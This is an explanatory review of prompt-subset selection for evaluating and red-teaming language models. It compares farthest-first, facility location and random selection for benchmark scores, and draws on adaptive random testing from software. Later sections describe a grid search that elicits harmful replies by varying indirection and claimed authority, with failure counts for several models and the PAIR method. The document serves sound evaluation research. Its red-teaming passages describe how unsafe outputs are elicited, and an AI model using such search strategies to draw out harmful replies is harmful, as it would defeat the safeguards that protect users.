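Experiments with spread-out prompts have tested whether a small subset of a benchmark gives models roughly the same scores as the whole benchmark, and whether spread-out tests find more failures than random tests do. A method can reproduce the scores without finding more failures, because an average over all prompts can be accurate even when the subset misses the exceptions a red team is looking for.

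### Reproducing benchmark scores

Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, compared farthest-first selection, random selection and facility location, with each method choosing the same number of prompts. They collected results from 18 models on 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction following and tool use. They selected 70 to 200 prompts and used each model's scores on those to predict its scores on the full collection.

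The table gives the average error as a percentage of the model's true score. In the overall figure, an overestimate in mathematics can cancel an underestimate in coding. The per-skill figure averages the size of the error in each of the five areas, so errors cannot cancel.

| Selection method | Overall error, 80 prompts | Overall error, 200 prompts | Per-skill error, 80 prompts | Per-skill error, 200 prompts |
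|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 5.0% | 5.3% | 14.1% | 11.3% |
| K-means | 8.0% | 6.1% | 25.4% | 14.1% |
| Random | 8.4% | 7.9% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| Farthest-first | 13.9% | 10.6% | 29.0% | 15.0% |
| Best correlated with total score | 40.0% | 37.1% | 48.6% | 46.9% |
| Hardest prompts | 69.3% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 68.4% |

Facility location was clearly better than random selection. The paper gives it a normalised error of 0.008 on a scale that runs from 0 for the best method at each budget to 1 for the worst, so the figure does not mean an error of 0.8%.

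Farthest-first selection had a larger overall error than random selection at all four prompt budgets with published raw errors. Its per-skill error was also larger with 80 and 120 prompts, about the same with 160, and smaller with 200.

The outliers that farthest-first selection favours are probably part of the problem. Yao and colleagues predict each benchmark's score with a plain average of the selected prompts' scores, so an outlier counts as much as a prompt that represents hundreds of others. In the earlier pool of 100 prompts with a single outlier, choosing two tests by farthest-first selection would give the outlier half the weight. Weighting each test by the number of prompts nearest to it would correct this and might improve farthest-first selection's predictions.

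The success of facility location also has caveats. Yao and colleagues embedded most prompts together with their correct answers or other grading material, which a red-team prompt may not have. They tuned one setting on 12 of the models and then tested the method on the other six, repeating this for three splits. They also set the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, which favors selections that span many benchmarks.

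Random selection may not have had this advantage. If it drew uniformly from the whole collection, about 16 of every 80 prompts came from MMLU-Pro, and many small benchmarks contributed none. It would be useful to compare facility location with a random sample that takes a fixed number of prompts from each benchmark. But facility location still comfortably beat random selection when Yao and colleagues removed the separation between benchmarks.

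Facility location had an overall error of 14.1% at 80 prompts when it used embeddings learned from which models had answered each prompt correctly, compared with 5.0% when it used text embeddings. Eighteen models were too few to learn stable embeddings. On one benchmark, prompt similarities computed from different splits of the models had a rank correlation of only 0.30. An evaluator with few past results is therefore probably better off with text embeddings.

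An evaluator with more past results can improve the prediction step as well as the selection. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, used the results of earlier models, typically 30, to fit a regression that predicts a model's full score from its scores on the chosen questions. This improved two existing methods without changing which questions they selected. Bowyer and colleagues got the best results by also choosing questions that predict the total score but share little information with one another. This also spreads the questions out, but it treats two questions as similar when the same models get them right, even if their wording is unrelated.

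### How good random subsets already are

Random selection is a strong baseline for estimating scores. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks among them, a random 10% of the questions gave an average error of 3.2 percentage points. TinyBenchmarks and Anchor Points, which choose questions using earlier models' results, had errors of 3.3 and 6.8 points. ZipBench, the best existing method in the comparison, had an error of 3.0 points.

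The weakness of random selection is an occasional large error. Models tend to find the same questions difficult, so a subset that happens to be too easy raises nearly every model's score at once. Ling and colleagues derive the typical size of this shared error for a subset of k questions from a benchmark of N:

s = σ √((N − k) / (k(N − 1))) × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M),

where M is the number of models, σ is the standard deviation of one model's scores across questions, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' scores. Evaluating more models shrinks only the term (1 − ρ)/M, so the part that comes from the correlation remains.

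For example, if many models each answer half of a 1,000-question benchmark correctly, and their results have a correlation of 0.3, the shared error on 100 random questions has a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. At least 5% of such random subsets give an average error above 5 points.

Ling and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing many random subsets and keeping the one on which a few cheap models' average scores best match their averages on a larger sample. With 10% of the questions, this lowered the error on the text benchmarks from 3.2 to 2.7 points. The method doesn't use embeddings or distances, so a subset can estimate scores well without being deliberately spread out.

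Subsets chosen with past results can also become less reliable as models improve, which matters because new models are often the ones an evaluator most needs to test. *Consistent and Distinctive* cites a warning from Zhang, Dorner and Hardt that predictions based on such subsets get worse for models stronger than the models whose results were used.

### Stable rankings from prompts that may not be spread out

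*Consistent and Distinctive* tests whether a subset of a benchmark's prompts ranks models in the same order as the full benchmark. The study used 66 models, four benchmarks, six encoders, three distance measures and six distance thresholds. Its selection method represents each benchmark as a graph in which every prompt is a node and lines join certain pairs. The method then searches for a maximum independent set, the largest set of prompts with no line between any two of them.

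The stated aim is a diverse set without near-duplicates, which would require joining prompts that are close together. As written, however, the method joins two prompts when their distance is at least the threshold θ. Since joined prompts can't both be selected, the method finds the largest group of prompts that are all less than θ apart, rather than a diverse set.

With nine prompts at positions 0 to 8 on a line and θ = 3, the rule as written allows {0, 1, 2}, which leaves the prompt at 8 six units from the nearest selected prompt. Joining prompts less than 3 apart would allow {0, 3, 6}, which has a covering radius of 2. Each set has three prompts, the most its rule allows.

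The description of what the software did may be wrong. According to one sentence, higher thresholds connect only highly similar prompts, which would make sense if the software compared similarities instead of distances. The selected sets grow from about 70 prompts at the lowest threshold to 593 at the highest, which is consistent with either comparison. The code would settle the question, but it is available only on request.

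The main result is that rankings were stable in 99.2% of the configurations that used a randomised solver. Rankings counted as stable if five runs of the same solver on the same graph gave a Kendall's W of at least 0.90, where 1 means the rankings are identical. This high agreement isn't surprising, because five runs that search the same graph for the same kind of set may well choose many of the same prompts.

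Random subsets would probably pass this test too, although the main results don't include any. Suppose the 66 models' accuracies on the science benchmark GPQA are evenly spread from 17% to 80%, the lowest and highest in the study. Five random subsets of 216 questions each, about the average size the solvers selected, would then have a W of roughly 0.99. With only 50 questions each, W would still be slightly above 0.90.

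Agreement with the full benchmark is more informative. The rank correlation was at least 0.95 in about 84% of configurations. It averaged 0.992 at the 80th-percentile threshold, where the subsets left out 37% to 45% of the prompts, and 0.905 at the 10th percentile, where they left out about 90%. Most of the low correlations came from IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, where similarity in wording predicts model performance less well. It could also predict performance less well on safety prompts.

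According to the discussion, a low correlation may be desirable because a diverse subset corrects the full benchmark's bias towards overrepresented topics. That argument depends on the subset being diverse. It also makes the method hard to fault, because the subset's results count as accurate when they match the full benchmark and can count as a correction when they don't.

These results show that model rankings can persist after many prompts are removed. If the selected prompts really were close together, the results also suggest that a subset doesn't have to be spread out to preserve a ranking. Neither version shows that spreading prompts out works better than choosing them at random.

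### Spread-out tests in software

Software testers have studied the second question, finding failures, since the early 2000s. Their method, adaptive random testing, generates a few random inputs at each step and runs the one farthest from all earlier tests. Farthest-first selection is similar but searches a whole pool at each step.

The method assumes that failure-causing inputs tend to lie close together. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) reviews the evidence for this in numerical programs. In one study of control functions for nuclear reactors, almost every fault caused failures in a single connected region. If such regions are common, an input next to one that passed is less likely to fail than an input far from every earlier test. Munshi and colleagues argue something similar for language models, that unsafe replies fill extended areas.

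Chen and colleagues report a comparison of adaptive random testing, which spreads out the tests, with random testing on 12 numerical programs containing deliberately inserted errors. In most cases, adaptive random testing needed 30% to 50% fewer tests on average to find the first failure. Other ways of spreading out the tests gave similar results, and none reduced the number by much more than half.

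Chen and Merkel explained this limit in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008). They imagined a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of the failure region but nothing about its location. Even this tester can't reduce the average number of tests before the first failure by more than half.

Suppose the failing inputs form a region that takes up a share θ of all inputs and is equally likely to be anywhere, and ignore the edges of the input space. Each test then has a chance θ of landing in the region, so n tests together have a chance of at most nθ. The best plan is a grid on which exactly one of 1/θ tests lands in the region. If θ is 1 in 1,000, that test is equally likely to be anywhere in the order, so the tester finds the region after about 500 tests on average, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

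The same argument shows that spreading tests out helps very little when the budget is small compared with 1/θ. For a failure region that takes up one ten-thousandth of the inputs:

| Tests | Best possible chance of a hit | Chance with random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |

A small random set of test prompts rarely contains prompts similar enough to be redundant, so spreading them out saves little effort.

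Prompt pools differ from this model because a random sample from a pool follows the pool's density, whereas random software tests are usually spread evenly over the input space on average. Suppose a pool of 10,000 prompts contains ten that cause failures, grouped together far from all the others. Starting from any ordinary prompt, farthest-first selection would choose one of the ten as its second test. A random sample of 100 prompts would include at least one of them only about 10% of the time. The limit of one half doesn't apply here, because farthest-first selection tends to pick isolated prompts and the failures in this example are isolated.

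If the ten failing prompts were instead in the middle of a dense group, farthest-first selection could easily use all 100 tests on outliers and miss all ten, while random selection would still have its 10% chance. Which method finds more failures therefore depends on whether the failures are in sparse or dense parts of the pool.

### Criticism of adaptive random testing

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, argued that the reported gains came from simulations and from programs that failed unrealistically often. They ran nearly ten trillion test cases on 3,727 programs with artificial faults. On a standard triangle-classification program, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long because it had to calculate so many distances. With a small, fixed number of tests, adaptive random testing was only slightly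 more likely than random testing to find a failure, which is consistent with the table above.

The objection about computing time is weaker for language models, though the objection about effectiveness still applies. Comparing an input with thousands of earlier ones takes far longer than running a simple program, but generating and grading a single model reply usually takes seconds, about as long as selecting an entire test set. Even a small improvement in the tests could therefore justify the extra computation.

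Meyer's reply, *Testing insights* (2011), rejected conclusions about testing that are based on artificial faults. Meyer's group tests real software and counts only faults that programmers made by mistake. The objection also applies to the favourable results on the 12 programs, because their errors were artificial. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that by the end of 2017, more than 55 studies had used artificial faults and only 12 studies had found real ones.

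Huang and colleagues list the conditions that favour adaptive random testing: a low failure rate, few dimensions, and a small number of compact failure regions. Of 73 simulation studies of the method with numerical inputs, 96% included two-dimensional inputs, very few went above four dimensions, and none went above 15. Most of Tsukagoshi and Sasano's dimension estimates for text embeddings were above 15, so the software results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on prompts.

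The choice of distance also matters. Chen and colleagues explain that a small distance should mean two inputs are likely to fail together. Huang and colleagues give the example of a program that checks dates. It treats "2019-01-31" and "2019-01-3X" differently because only the first is a valid date, even though they differ by one character. It handles "1998-12-24" like the first date, even though every digit differs. An encoder that places a harmful request next to a harmless one creates the same problem for prompts.

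### Mapping failures on a grid

Munshi and colleagues ran the closest equivalent for language models, a search over prompts arranged in a 625-cell grid by indirection and claimed authority. With 15,000 queries per model, the search filled 63% of the cells on Llama-3-8B, 36% on GPT-OSS-20B and 72% on GPT-5-Mini. They also tested random prompts with the same number of queries. In the table, a cell fails if its most harmful reply scored above 0.5.

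| Target model | Cells filled by the search | Failing cells | Cells filled by random prompts | Failing cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 33 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 31–56 | 0 |

The paper gives two different figures for random prompts on GPT-5-Mini, hence the range.

The search found failures in about 12 times as many cells as random prompts did on Llama-3-8B, and in almost 50 times as many on GPT-OSS-20B. Nearly all of this advantage came from reaching more cells. Among the cells that each method filled on Llama-3-8B, 94% failed with the search and 91% with random prompts. On GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 64% and 60%, though the 60% is based on only five cells.

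The random prompts must have been very similar to one another on these two axes, because 15,000 prompts spread evenly across the square would have filled nearly every cell. The experiment therefore compares an active search with a narrow source of prompts, and a more varied random source could have done much better. The results also count cells instead of prompts, so random testing may have found thousands of failures on Llama-3-8B, all in the same 30 cells.

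Filling more cells does not always mean finding more failures. On GPT-OSS-20B, an automated red-teaming method called PAIR filled 395 cells, compared with 227 for the grid search, but only 73 of PAIR's cells failed, compared with 146 for the grid search. The grid search is directed toward failures as well as variety because it builds on the most harmful prompt in each cell, whereas a covering design selects prompts only by their positions.

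The number of failures also depends on how the evaluator scores the replies. When Munshi and colleagues replaced their ten-category measure of harm with a toxicity classifier, the search on Llama-3-8B still filled 62% of the cells, but the number of failing cells fell from 370 to 288 because the classifier often missed harmful content written in a neutral or technical tone.

Coverage can vary considerably between runs. Munshi and colleagues tested five more models three times each, with a smaller budget. On Mistral Large 3, the search filled an average of 28% of the cells, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. A modest difference in coverage between two models may therefore be due to chance. Prompts in 28 cells caused failures on all five models, so a prompt style that works against one model is a sensible place to start testing another.

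### A direct comparison on failures

Yao and colleagues compared farthest-first selection with random selection from the same pool, but they measured scores rather than failures. Munshi and colleagues counted failures, but their search generated new prompts instead of choosing from a fixed pool. A direct test would choose the same number of prompts from one pool by farthest-first and by random selection, then count the failures in each set.

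Comparing farthest-first selection with random selection is easiest on a pool of prompts that the target model has already answered several times each. The researcher can then try any number of selections by looking up the results, without running the model again. The comparison should use many random selections, and farthest-first selections from many starting prompts, because chance has a large effect on small counts. If 100 prompts in a pool of 10,000 cause failures, a random selection of 500 will contain five of them on average, but about one selection in eight will contain eight or more. A single farthest-first selection that contained eight would therefore be weak evidence that the method is better.

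The comparison should also count how many kinds of failure each method finds, since ten versions of one attack may be less useful than three unrelated ones. People could sort the failures into kinds, or the researcher could use a second encoder to sort them. Using the encoder that selected the prompts would favour farthest-first selection, which chooses prompts that the encoder places far apart.

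The comparison needs more than one pool, because the result depends on where the failures are. Farthest-first selection should do better on a pool of ordinary user queries with a few isolated attacks, while random selection may do better on a pool scraped from the web, with plenty of gibberish. Testing each pool before and after cleaning would show how much of the difference comes from outliers.

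### Other meanings of coverage

Red-teaming papers often report "coverage" without measuring any distance. Jailbreak-Zero uses the word for policy categories, RedTopic for clusters of topics, and RACA for a model's internal representations. Huang and colleagues describe coverage in software testing, where it can mean the share of a program's branches or statements that the tests run.

These measures can be useful, but none of them limits how far an untested prompt can be from the nearest test. For example, if a policy has ten categories and one prompt is enough to cover each, ten prompts can achieve 100% coverage even though other prompts in the same categories may be very different from all ten.

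The share of filled cells in a grid doesn't determine the covering radius either. On a 25 × 25 grid over the unit square, 81 well-placed cells, or 13% of the total, are enough to put every point within 0.113 of a test. But filling 36% of the cells, all on one side, leaves some points about 0.6 from the nearest test. Munshi and colleagues filled 36% of the cells on GPT-OSS-20B, but their search left much of the area with highly indirect prompts unexplored. A map of the empty cells is therefore more informative than the percentage alone.

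"Dispersion" can mean the covering radius, but Huang and colleagues define it as the largest distance from any test to its nearest other test. Their definition doesn't account for the untested parts of the region. If all four tests in the unit square were at the centre, their dispersion would be zero by this definition, but their covering radius would be 0.707.

Diversity scores have a similar limitation, because a program rewarded for varied prompts can sometimes earn the reward by rewording the same strategy. An evaluator can check for this by reading a sample of the prompts scored as most different.
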